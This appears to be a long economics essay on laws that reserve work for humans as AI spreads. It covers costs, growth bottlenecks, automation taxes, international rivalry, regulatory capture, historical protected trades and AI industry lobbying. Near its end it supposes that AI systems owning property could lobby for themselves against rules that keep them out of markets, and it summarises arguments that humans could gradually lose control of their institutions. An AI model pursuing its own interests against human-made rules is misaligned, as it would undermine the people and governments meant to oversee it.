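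Sponsors of Colorado's law also value human connection. Kyle Mullica, a state senator, said in EIN Presswire's *Law to Establish Guardrails for AI in Healthcare Goes into Effect* that no algorithm can replace the "expertise, nuance, and connection" of human professionals. Better AI could provide the expertise, but a more accurate robot wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks a dying patient should hear the news from another person. Gates also sees employment as an important source of dignity for workers. A job may not provide that dignity if a person has the job only because the law excludes a better machine, though chess players don't seem to mind that computers play better.

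People also need time to adjust. A 25-year-old who loses a job to AI may be able to train for another, while a 55-year-old with a mortgage may never earn as much again. If a government phases AI in over ten years, the older worker can get close to retirement and younger people can avoid entering a shrinking occupation. This argument supports only temporary protection, and only if young people have other work or another source of income.

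Critics think such laws would make services more expensive and worse. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, told Reason that New York's bill was "shortsighted at best and protectionist at worst", because AI improves quality and lowers cost in the professions the bill covers. Reason also cites studies that link companion chatbots to less anxiety, depression and loneliness. For someone who can't afford $150 for a session, a ban on AI therapy may mean no therapy. Critics also have some reason to suspect protectionism. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, presents it as protecting the public, but she described the package of bills it belonged to as a way to protect the workforce from companies' use of AI.

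Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects to New York's bill on free speech grounds. He argues that it would unconstitutionally limit access to information, and that nobody would ask libraries to remove their books on law or mental health. A chatbot that answers questions about a user's own symptoms does more than a book can, but much of what it provides is still information. The objection applies less to reserved work that doesn't involve giving advice, such as bathing a patient or firing someone.

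Better AI would weaken the safety argument for banning AI therapy and strengthen the objection about cost. If chatbots sometimes encourage suicide, keeping them away from vulnerable clients could be worth a lot of money, but the same ban could cause deaths if chatbots become safer than the average therapist. Lawmakers who wanted to keep therapy human would then have to argue that human therapy is valuable in itself or that therapists should be protected, and tell clients that they were paying more for a less effective treatment.

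## What reservation costs, and how rivals that do not reserve work affect it

When clients pay more for less effective therapy, it helps to count the extra price and the lost quality separately, because the extra price has an upper limit and the lost quality may not.

### The extra price

When a $20-an-hour worker does a job that a robot would do for $10, the buyer pays an extra $10 an hour. The extra cost grows if the robot gets cheaper, but it can't exceed the $20 wage. For a whole country, it can't exceed the total wages of workers in reserved jobs.

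Gates told Axios he could imagine reserving 40% of jobs, which gives an idea of how large the reserved sector could be. If those jobs pay average wages, and wages are 53% of output as in the US in 2026, the reserved workers earn about 21% of output. The table shows how this ceiling changes if the economy grows by 20% a year and the number of reserved workers stays the same.

| Years of growth | Reserved wages stay fixed | Reserved wages rise 10% a year | Reserved wages rise with output |
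|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 21% | 21% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 8.9% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 3.7% | 21% |
| 30 | 0.1% | 1.6% | 21% |

If wages stay fixed, the cost of reserving work soon becomes too small to matter. But people whose income from other sources is growing would probably demand higher wages. If wages rise as fast as output, buyers keep giving up as much as a fifth of everything the country produces.

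Most of that money isn't lost, though, because the workers receive it. Suppose the worker who earns $20 an hour would value an hour off at $12. The buyer pays $10 more than the robot would cost, the worker is $8 better off than at home, and the country loses only $2. If the robot's cost falls to $1, the loss rises to $11, but it can never exceed $12, the value of the worker's hour off. People who object to the cost of reserved work often mean the $10, while economists worry mainly about the $2.

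The ceiling leaves out the loss to people who go without a service, such as a family that can afford a robot nanny at $10 an hour but not a human at $20, because that loss doesn't appear in anyone's wages.

### The quality forgone

In medicine, the loss from lower-quality work can be much larger than the wage bill. Suppose a million people a year have a cancer that a scan could reveal. If doctors miss 10% of these cancers and machines would miss 1%, reserving the work for doctors means 90,000 more missed cancers. If a tenth of those patients die as a result, and society would pay $10 million to prevent a death, the loss is $90 billion a year. The wage bill for 20,000 doctors earning $400,000 each would be $8 billion.

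In transport, the loss from lower quality could start out smaller than the workers' pay and outgrow it as people get richer. Suppose truck and taxi drivers cause 5,000 deaths a year and machines would cause 500. At $10 million per death, the 4,500 extra deaths are a loss of $45 billion, while three million drivers at $50,000 each earn $150 billion. But richer people will pay more to avoid dying. If incomes grow tenfold and the value people put on safety grows with them, the loss rises to $450 billion, even if the drivers' pay hasn't changed. Economic growth can therefore make the extra price of human work trivial without making up for its lower quality.

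In both examples, the machine can at best eliminate the mistakes people make now. The benefit could be greater if machines develop treatments that no human doctor could provide. Restrepo asks whether anyone would keep sick children from such care because it lacked "the human touch". Probably very few parents would. A country could avoid most of this loss by letting machines diagnose and treat patients, and reserving only the work of looking after them.

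### Which reservations slow growth

The ceiling on the extra price is also less reassuring if the reserved workers' wages can rise sharply. Whether they can depends on whether the workers do bottleneck work, which the economy needs more of to grow, or supplementary work, which it doesn't. In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute even if people keep some supplementary work, so reserving juries or child care needn't slow growth. Reserving bottleneck work such as energy, research or logistics would slow it.

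Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model production as a chain in which weak links hold back the rest. In a simple version of their formula, output is

Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀),

where each Yᵢ is the amount done of one of ten tasks. If people do 10 units of every task, output is 1. If machines raise all ten tasks a hundredfold, output is 100. But if the law reserves one task, which stays at 10 units while the others rise a hundredfold, output is only 9.2. Reserving a tenth of the work has cost the country 91% of what it could have produced.

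The workers who do the reserved task see their share of income rise from 10% to 92% and their pay go up 84-fold. This is a political problem, because reserving a task hurts the rest of the economy most in the same cases where it benefits that task's workers most.

In Jones and Tonetti's model every task is essential, so even reserved child care would eventually hold back growth. Restrepo's distinction seems more accurate for work whose volume depends on the number of people. A country with a thousand times the output doesn't have a thousand times as many toddlers or burglary trials, though it may well have a thousand times as many shipments and commercial disputes. Requiring a human jury for every contract dispute could therefore make juries a bottleneck.

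Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared, even with machines improving as fast as they did. They call one of their measurements "heroic" because they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to work out which tasks had been automated and when. Freezing every task is also much more drastic than reserving a few occupations. Still, it makes sense that most of the gain came from handing more tasks to machines, since machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers.

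The future cost depends on how fast the economy would otherwise grow. If AI continues past patterns, growth in Jones and Tonetti's model reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, also argues that faster growth requires automating the vast majority of weak links. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026) calls Jones's view too cautious and forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Permanently reserving one weak link for humans would cost little in the slow scenario but an enormous amount in the fast ones. Growth forecasts can miss this cost entirely. For example, *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, leaves out rules that would keep lawyers' or judges' work human, though its developers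 hope to add them.

### Taxing automation instead

A tax on automation like the one Gates proposes is less strict than a reservation, because employers can still automate wherever the benefit exceeds the tax.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that such a tax could even raise profits. As in Chen's model, a firm that replaces a worker keeps the saving, while other firms bear most of the lost sales. In their example, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs recover 30% of their pay. Replacing a $20 worker therefore saves the firm $14 but costs the industry $7 in sales. If many firms compete and each further task is harder to automate, they automate twice as much as would maximize their combined profits. A tax of $7 per replaced worker would correct this.

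That tax wouldn't save the worker in Gates's example, since a $10 robot would still cost only $17. The figures are also assumed, not measured, and the basic model covers a single industry whose owners spend none of their profits on its products. If workers recovered all of their lost income, the best tax would be zero. So the argument supports a tax during a painful transition, but not a permanent reservation.

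Jackson and Kanik would leave automation alone and tax the workers who gain from it, such as machine-learning engineers, to compensate those who lose. The tax doesn't reduce output in their model, because everyone works the same amount whatever the tax. But the plan depends on some workers gaining from automation, so it would stop working once machines could do every job.

Any of these taxes is harder to sustain if other countries don't have one. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways such a tax can make a country less competitive. AI firms that stay have less to invest, and those that can move may take their data centers or reported profits elsewhere. A tax on customers' use of AI is harder to escape than a tax on data centers, because customers move less easily than computing does.

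The best tax also depends on who owns the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays foreign companies for AI, with the owners' surplus set at about an eighth of output. Taxes on corporate profits, robots and tokens largely miss this surplus because it leaves the country as license fees. A tax on AI revenue earned in the country, or on the fees as they leave, reaches it. Wossnig also reports the objection that taxing only domestic AI providers effectively subsidizes foreign ones.

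### When a faster rival matters

Suppose two countries start with economies of the same size. One reserves freight and research for people and grows by 20% a year, while the other automates them and grows by 25%. After 30 years, the first economy is 237 times its original size and the second is 808 times, or 3.4 times as large as the first. The slower country is still far richer than it was, and it would reach its rival's year-30 size in less than seven more years.

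The gap exists because the reservation slows growth. If a country instead reserved child care, and this kept its output 5% lower without slowing growth, its rival would be only about 5% ahead after 30 years.

The danger of a 3.4-fold gap in output depends on how much the rival spends on its military. If the rival spends 3% of its output, the slower country can match it by spending about 10%. If the rival spends 30%, the slower country cannot match it, because that would take 102% of its output. It may not need to match the rival, since a nuclear arsenal or strong allies can deter a much larger country. Danes aren't worried that Germany's economy is roughly ten times the size of theirs, but the two countries are allies.

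Governments don't always know what a rival intends, and many will judge their security by relative strength. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that states will guard their relative power, and suggests that automated labor could become the source of economic competitiveness. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. AI could add to the danger by making it hard to tell which country is ahead.

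*Some Simple Economics of AGI* expresses this rivalry as

U = m₁ − ψm₂,

where U is a country's security, m₁ is its own AI capability, m₂ is its rival's, and ψ is how much the rival's strength counts against it. The paper uses the formula to explain why neither country wants to pause AI development alone. If we put economic size in place of AI capability, the slower country scores 237 − 808ψ after 30 years. With ψ at 0.1, its security is 156, far above the 0.9 it started with. With ψ at 0.5, it falls from 0.5 to −167, although the country has become 237 times richer. Two friendly countries can therefore ignore a gap that would terrify two enemies.

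Commercial pressure depends more on what a country sells than on its size. A barber in the slower country doesn't compete with robots abroad, but a translator competes with them for customers both at home and abroad. Richer buyers in the rival country can also bid up the prices of oil, metals and other things both countries need. Francis Fong, a Hong Kong technology commentator, warns that restricting automation in one country alone would drive capital and talent to markets with looser rules.

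Companies and politicians may invoke rivalry even where it hardly applies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents how American policymakers use the "AI race" with China to argue against regulation at home. This argument has some force against reserving research or freight for humans but very little against reserving kindergartens, so governments should consider which kind of work is at stake.

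### What a country could do about it

A country that requires people to make something could tax imports of it that machines make. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest a similar charge to accompany automation taxes, by analogy with border charges on carbon. For a translation that costs $100 from a person and $1 from a machine, the charge would have to be about $99. Customs officers would need to know who did the work, but a machine's translation can look just like a person's. Foreign suppliers would gain by passing off machine work as human, and their customers would have a reason not to ask. Taxing all imported translations would avoid this problem, but it would also shut out human translators abroad and invite retaliation. Neither tax would help exporters, who would still have to compete with machines in other countries.

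Countries could instead agree on common limits. Gates has suggested nuclear inspections, aviation rules and environmental treaties as models for cooperation on AI, according to International Business Times' *Bill Gates Warns AI Could Erase Jobs Permanently*. A treaty that reserved freight work for humans would be harder to monitor than a nuclear treaty, because inspectors would have to cover every warehouse and truck depot rather than a limited number of sites and materials. Large data centers might be easier to monitor, but their electricity use doesn't show whether they are routing trucks or predicting protein structures.

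A government that cheated on a treaty reserving freight and research for humans could grow by 25% a year while the other countries grew by 20%. If the others found out after two years, the cheater would be about 9% ahead, which they could probably tolerate if they were free to automate in response. If they found out after 30 years, they might be unable to do anything about it. A country would gain almost nothing by cheating on a similar treaty for child care, so that treaty would be easy to keep but also of little use.

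*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries toward a moratorium on superintelligence. Reserving work for humans is unlikely to have the same appeal. A country might fear a rival's superintelligence, but the only reason to fear a rival's robot truck drivers is the wealth they create.

The cheapest option is to reserve only local consumer services, such as child care, haircuts and care for the elderly. A rival country gains little by automating the same services. The reserving country has to check only its own providers, and the people who gain by cheating are mostly local businesses and their customers. On Imas's broad definition, such services employ a little under a third of US workers. But that definition includes health care, where more patients could die if the work stayed human, so a sensible reservation would cover fewer jobs.

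Finally, a country could reserve more than this and accept that it will fall behind. It would need to know other countries' military strength and whether they would use it, but it wouldn't need to verify how they organize their work. A rival that had promised to leave it alone would gain by breaking that promise, and the temptation could grow as the gap widened. Even without a war, the country might lose control of its economy. In Wossnig's simulation of a country that imports its AI, foreigners end up owning about 70% of its capital, and almost all of it if AI's owners take a growing share of output. The foreign owners' companies would then employ or oppose the workers whose jobs the law reserves.

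## How protected trades kept their privileges and lost them

Workers in reserved jobs would have to defend those jobs against companies that could do the work for less. Other trades have been in this position, and some kept their protection for decades after a cheaper method arrived. Much of the theory of how they did so dates from the 1960s and 1970s.

### How a small group gets its way

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in their chapter on the article. Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". In exchange, the industry gives political parties votes and resources such as campaign money. It seldom asks for cash subsidies, because they attract newcomers who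 take a share. It would rather have the state keep newcomers out or hold back a substitute, as butter producers wanted with margarine.

The public puts up with protected trades' privileges because each person loses so little. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 per person at the time. For most people, studying the limits and campaigning against them would have taken time worth more than $25, while an oil company could have millions at stake.

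The economist Mancur Olson had already explained why a large group can be weaker than a small one in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a lobbying campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who paid nothing. A member will therefore pay for the whole campaign only if

F × V > C,

where V is the value of the new rule to the group, F is the member's share of that value and C is the cost of the campaign. Suppose a rule is worth $100 million and the campaign costs $5 million. If four equal firms share the benefit, each gains $25 million, so any of them would pay for the campaign alone. If 10,000 workers share it, each gains $10,000, and they all have a reason to leave the bill to someone else.

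Large groups can still organize if membership brings other benefits or is compulsory. Doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. Unions prospered once they dealt with employers, who could make workers join. Olson concluded that unions' political power was a by-product of this role in the workplace. If employers no longer needed a union's members, the union would lose that role and probably much of its political influence, even though its members could still vote.

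Stigler's own evidence includes the railroads, which used the law against trucks, a cheaper competitor. By the early 1930s, trucks had begun to take freight from the railroads, and every US state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and could therefore compete with the train. Limits tended to be looser in states where farmers had many trucks, presumably because farmers there were powerful enough to oppose the railroads. Trucks still took much of the railroads' business in the long run.

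Stigler also looked at which professions had won licensing laws. In 1960, about 40% of people in the licensed professions worked for an employer, compared with almost 90% in the unlicensed ones. Employers have a reason to fight a license that would raise wages, while a self-employed dentist's customers are too scattered to fight one. By this logic, therapists in private practice should find it easier to get protection from AI than call-center agents, whose employers want to replace them.

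Stigler admitted that some of his statistics on licensing were weak, and an essay in ProMarket criticizes his article for overclaiming. The economist Sam Peltzman offers a milder version of Stigler's argument, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). A rule can make people safer on balance and still shut out competitors, as drug-safety requirements do when only large companies can afford to meet them. Similarly, a ban on AI therapy could protect both clients and therapists' incomes, so it isn't necessarily a bad idea just because therapists benefit.

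### Why protection is hard to remove

A trade may fight to keep a protection that no longer makes its members richer. *The Transitional Gains Trap* (Tullock, 1975) explains that this happens because the value of a privilege gets built into prices. The standard example is the New York taxi medallion, a permit that the city issued in limited numbers. Suppose the shortage of cabs lets a medallion's owner earn an extra $60,000 a year. If investors want a 5% return, the medallion will sell for $1.2 million. The first owner, who got it almost free, makes a fortune, but for the second owner the extra $60,000 is only a normal return on the purchase price. The second owner would still lose the $1.2 million if the city lifted the limit. One medallion actually sold for $1.26 million, according to the Manhattan Institute, a think tank.

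Lifting the limit on taxi licenses gradually doesn't solve the problem. *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis* (Kay, 2004) points out that no one would buy an asset that is certain to lose value. Dublin reduced the losses of existing operators by giving them new licenses, which they could sell to newcomers. In New York, medallion owners had every reason to fight, but Uber and similar services gave passengers another way to get a ride, and they didn't need medallions to operate. These services drove fares down, as *The unintended consequences of Uber* (The Troy Messenger) notes, and medallions lost most of their value.

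Workers can't sell their jobs, but they do pay for them through training. A student who gives up $300,000 in fees and wages to become a doctor is buying a share of whatever extra income the license provides. Tullock (1986), in *Transitional Gains and Transfers*, made a similar argument about universities. The first graduates did well because degrees were scarce. Then more people enrolled, until a degree paid no better than going straight to work. Even then, students halfway through would have lost out if the university had closed.

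This trap would help a permanent reservation last, because each new class of nurses would have paid to get in and would want to keep the robots out. It would also make temporary protection hard to end. Unless the government closes the trade to newcomers right away, younger people will train for the protected jobs and come to depend on them too.

### Five trades that faced a cheaper method

Craft guilds controlled many trades in European towns for centuries. Ogilvie (2014), in *The Economics of Guilds*, describes a deal in which rulers gave guild members exclusive rights to a trade, the members charged monopoly prices, and the rulers received part of the profit in return for enforcing those rights. In a later book, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Medieval Guilds* (2019), Ogilvie writes that guilds sometimes benefited the public but mainly enriched their members and held off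 competitors and innovators. One innovation they opposed was the ribbon loom, which let one person weave many ribbons at once. The Holy Roman Emperor banned it in 1685, and a successor renewed the ban in 1719, which suggests that people were still using it.

Guilds weakened as production moved to the countryside, where towns couldn't enforce guild rules. They also depended on rulers, who could withdraw their support. Henry VIII dissolved English guilds in the 1530s and 1540s, partly because he wanted their property, though some guilds later came back. France's revolutionary assembly abolished the French guilds in 1791.

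American locomotive firemen kept their jobs after diesel locomotives, which had no need for someone to feed a steam boiler, made their original work unnecessary. In 1937 the firemen's union got the railroads to keep a fireman on most diesels, arguing that a second person made trains safer. The railroads paid the wages and passed on what they could to their customers. The union's main source of leverage was a national rail strike, which could work even if the firemen did nothing useful, because the railroads still needed engineers and other workers who might refuse to cross a picket line.

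In August 1963, with a strike about to begin, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration. The arbitrators let the railroads eliminate about 90% of firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards, although many long-serving firemen could stay until they retired. The union kept fighting until 1972, when it accepted a gradual phase-out after the firemen had held on for 35 years.

Gas station attendants in New Jersey have done even better with much less power. The state banned self-service in 1949, after a self-service station in Hackensack undercut its rivals. The official reason was fire safety. Attendants have little money for lobbying, and a strike would be little threat, since drivers in other states pump their own gas. Drivers bear the cost of the ban. If it adds 10 cents a gallon, someone who buys 10 gallons a week pays an extra $52 a year.

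But drivers are also the ban's main supporters. In a 2022 Rutgers-Eagleton poll, 73% of New Jersey residents preferred to have someone pump their gas. A bill to allow self-service failed that year even though the station owners' association, whose members were struggling to find workers, backed it. Stigler's theory explains quite well how the ban began, but not why it survived after the station owners turned against it.

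The Jones Act of 1920 protects American coastal shipping from cheaper foreign ships and crews, not from machines. A ship that carries goods between two US ports must be built in the United States, owned by Americans and crewed mostly by Americans. Shipyards, shipping companies and sailors' unions defend the law with money and votes. They also argue that the country would need its own ships and sailors in a war. People in Hawaii and Puerto Rico bear much of the cost because so many of their goods come by sea, while most Americans hardly notice it.

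The law has lasted for more than a century, but the trade has shrunk. The fleet of large oceangoing ships covered by the act fell from more than 250 in 1980 to fewer than 100. Reserving a trade can keep competitors out, but it can't make customers buy the service. Companies can use trucks, trains or pipelines instead, or buy from abroad. New England has imported natural gas by sea partly because there was no eligible ship to bring it from the Gulf Coast.

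In 1960, the West Coast dockworkers' union agreed to let employers bring in new machinery in return for about $5 million a year, which paid for early retirement and guaranteed wages. The union could ask for this because it could close the ports, and employers could afford it because the machinery saved them more than that. Containers later eliminated most of the old dock jobs, but the deal made the loss much easier for the people already working in them.

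About 45,000 dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% raise over six years. Donald Trump publicly backed them against automation that December, and they kept their ban on fully automated terminals. Shipping companies and their customers pay for the raise and the ban. When the contract expires in 2030, the union's bargaining position will depend on how well the ports could run without its members.

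### What the workers could still use

Once machines can replace the strikers, a strike works only if employers still need someone who will stop work in sympathy. The locomotive firemen could rely on the engineers, but a fully automated railroad would have nobody left to join them. Workers therefore get the best terms if they bargain before the machines are ready, as the West Coast dockworkers did. They also need to be paid early or have someone else enforce the deal, because a strike won't help them if the employer later breaks the deal.

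A guild could pay a ruler for protection even if its workers were replaceable, because the payments came out of the high prices that protection made possible. But companies that want to use machines can usually offer more. Suppose the law reserves 100,000 jobs for people at $20 an hour, the workers would value an hour off at $12, and a robot costs $10 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, the jobs are worth $1.6 billion a year to the workers, while switching to robots would save $2 billion. If the robots' cost falls to $1 an hour, the saving rises to $3.8 billion, but the most the workers can offer is still $1.6 billion. If politicians simply sold the rule to the highest bidder, the workers would lose. They can win if the savings would go to millions of customers who don't organize, or if politicians care about something besides money.

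Workers can vote whether or not anyone needs their labor, as long as elections still decide who governs. But 100,000 votes spread across a large country don't decide many elections, so a protected trade usually needs support from people outside it. That support could be hard to win if reserved jobs were the only good jobs left. Someone who wanted to be a nurse and couldn't get a place might resent human nurses as excluded weavers resented the guild. A protected trade that was open to newcomers would probably have more supporters, but each worker would get less work and pay.

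Public sympathy for a trade can also outlast the need for it, as New Jersey's gas station attendants show. But their service is pleasant on a cold day and costs drivers little. If attendants caused ten times as many fires as drivers filling their own tanks, the state's ban on self-service would probably not have lasted. Voters may likewise stay loyal to human kindergarten teachers for generations, but they probably wouldn't stay loyal to doctors who missed ten times as many cancers as an AI.

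The military argument for the Jones Act is less secure because it depends on the government needing sailors in a war. It would be much weaker once ships could sail themselves.

### When AI companies lobby against reservation

Capture usually favors protected workers because the people who pay for the protection are scattered. AI could change this by giving a few large companies a lot to gain from ending the protection. In the example with $2 billion in savings, suppose five AI companies would keep a quarter of the savings, or $100 million a year each. By Olson's reasoning, any one of them would fund a $50 million campaign alone. If competition forced them to pass on nearly all the savings to customers, they would have less reason to fund one.

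AI companies already spend heavily on politics, though not yet on this question. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to federal candidates. It wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It spent at least $54 million on the 2026 midterm elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Public First, an Anthropic-backed rival network that wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million.

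Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of the winners were in safe seats. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a few days before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future's best-known success was in a New York primary, where it spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, two allied super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Republican senator, Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Republicans usually win easily.

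Two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. The industry seems to have expected this. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that the super PAC, Leading the Future, planned ads about immigration and economic opportunity that might not mention AI. Doug Fiefia won a Utah state Senate race after attacking AI super PAC money, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

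AI money could still win. The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The two networks were also fighting about safety rules, not about reserving jobs for people. Anthropic supports stricter safety rules, but it sells AI that does office work, so it might well side with its rivals against a law that kept that work for people.

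Olson thought that a small group of firms tends to win on narrow matters that nobody else follows, but has no special advantage on questions that divide the whole country. AI was a national question in 2026, so his theory suggests the industry would do better on narrow exemptions. For example, a clause in a hospital-funding bill could let robots count toward the required number of nurses, and hardly any voters would hear of it.

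Direct lobbying suits narrow questions like this, and it is growing. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports that from July to September 2026, Nvidia spent $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each company. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* reports that Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The industry invests hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure, so it could easily spend a hundred times as much on lobbying if a reservation threatened a large part of its sales.

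The American system favors whoever wants to keep the law as it is. A federal bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a presidential veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This currently helps AI companies, because few jobs are reserved for people and the companies only have to block new laws. If Congress reserved nursing for people, nurses would have the easier task, because they would only have to block a repeal. State laws are more exposed, since one federal act could override dozens of them. AI companies have already tried and failed to get Congress to prohibit state regulation of AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US*.

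Companies will also be able to use AI to lobby. An AI system could read every bill in every state legislature, draft amendments and write a different letter to each lawmaker for less than the salary of one human lobbyist. Unions and professional associations could use the same tools, so this might not favor either side at first. But if better AI costs more to run, or if companies keep their best models for themselves, the side with more money would have the more skillful lobbyists. AI systems that owned property could eventually lobby for themselves, and they would have their own reasons to oppose rules that keep them out of a market.

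Capture depends on scattered customers staying quiet, and cheap AI could lead them to speak up. The oil buyers in Stigler's example stayed quiet partly because it took too much time to find out what the import limits cost them. A family's AI assistant could work out in seconds that a human-only rule adds $3,000 a year to the cost of a grandparent's care, and offer to write to their senator. Each family would still be tempted to leave the campaigning to others, but many would probably send a letter if it took no effort. Some might write to defend the rule because they were glad to have a person looking after their grandparent.

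## What happens to human leverage when workers, taxpayers and soldiers are not needed

Senators have a reason to read letters from voters, who can vote them out of office. Governments have also had to pay attention to ordinary people because governments needed their work, taxes and military service. If machines did the work, generated the taxable income and fought the wars, people could still have the right to vote, but they would depend on those in power to keep honoring it.

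### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies without any AI trying to seize it. Its premise is that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to function. A company has to pay workers enough that they turn up, a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a religion dies out unless people pass it on.

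AI could remove the need for people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost every role, including making decisions, producing art and keeping someone company. Competition could then push employers to replace people even if nobody set out to do so. If one bank's staff take a week to approve a loan and a rival's AI takes a second, the first bank has to copy its rival or lose customers. Governments also compete with one another, so they would face similar pressure.

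When people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist in others, even if they try to use one institution to protect themselves from another. For example, they might vote for a law that reserves nursing for humans. Robot makers could lobby against it and pay for films and advertisements in which robot nurses seem normal. If the law is repealed, nurses pay less tax, so the government depends a little more on robot makers for revenue the next time it has to choose between the two groups.

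Kulveit and colleagues conclude that the loss of influence could become permanent, and they think it could even end in human extinction, since people need a lot of resources to live. Human-only industries could fail long before that if institutions stopped looking after people they no longer needed. How likely this is depends on how much institutions have treated people well because they needed them, and the evidence differs for taxes, votes and military service.

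### Taxpayers and the example of oil

A government that lives on taxes from wages has a selfish reason to educate its people. Suppose a child's schooling costs $100,000 and raises their income by $10,000 a year for 40 years. If the government takes 30% of the extra income, it gets back $120,000. If machines do all the work and the child never earns a wage, the government gets nothing back.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare this with the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies. A government that gets its money from oil or minerals has less reason to pay for schools, courts and roads. They expect income from AI to have the same effect, and they extend the argument to human-only work. Most parents, they argue, would probably still want a human teacher, but whoever controlled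 the money would have no incentive to fund the school. Many of the jobs that Imas expects people to keep, such as teaching and nursing, depend heavily on public money.

Oil doesn't always lead to neglect, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, and each then had a single autocrat for decades. Both earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109.

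Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share oil money when they fear for their survival. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar, so he had good reason to buy support. The Omanis therefore had leverage even though the government didn't need their taxes. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of rebellion would work against a government with advanced AI, because it could use AI to spot nearly every plot and cheap drones to fight an uprising.

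Researchers also disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than similar countries without oil. Because the exporters might have been undemocratic even without oil, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over time, some back to 1800, and found that they generally didn't become less democratic as their resource income grew. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil had hindered democracy only since the 1970s, when governments took over the foreign oil companies and began keeping most of the profits.

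If Andersen and Ross are right, who receives the money matters more than where it comes from. AI profits go first to private companies, and a government that depended on taxes from five AI companies would have to bargain with those five instead of with millions of workers. The companies could threaten to move or to stop investing, which would give them much of the leverage that taxpayers used to have. Governments are still far from depending on companies this way. By Drago and Laine's figures, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022. Drago and Laine suggest watching for a rise toward the share of revenue that Norway (30%) or Saudi Arabia (75%) gets from oil.

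Norway is the usual counterexample to the resource curse. It has stayed democratic and saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine point out that Norway already had a stable democracy and an honest bureaucracy when it found oil. They also cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil but those that were already fairly democratic didn't. This is more encouraging than Drago and Laine suggest, since many of the companies that earn money from AI are in established democracies. But Norwegians kept most of their leverage. The oil industry employs only a small part of the workforce, and the government still needs everyone else to staff its hospitals, pay taxes and defend the country. We therefore can't infer from Norway's success how a democracy would treat citizens if it didn't need their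 work, taxes or military service.

### Voters and the threat of revolt

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites gave ordinary people the vote because they feared revolution. Elites could have kept control of the government and promised protesters money instead, but they could also have stopped paying once the protesters went home. If workers can organize a serious revolt in only one year out of ten, a promise of $100 a year is worth very little to them, because the elite has no reason to keep it in the other nine. The vote is worth more because it gives workers some power in those years too.

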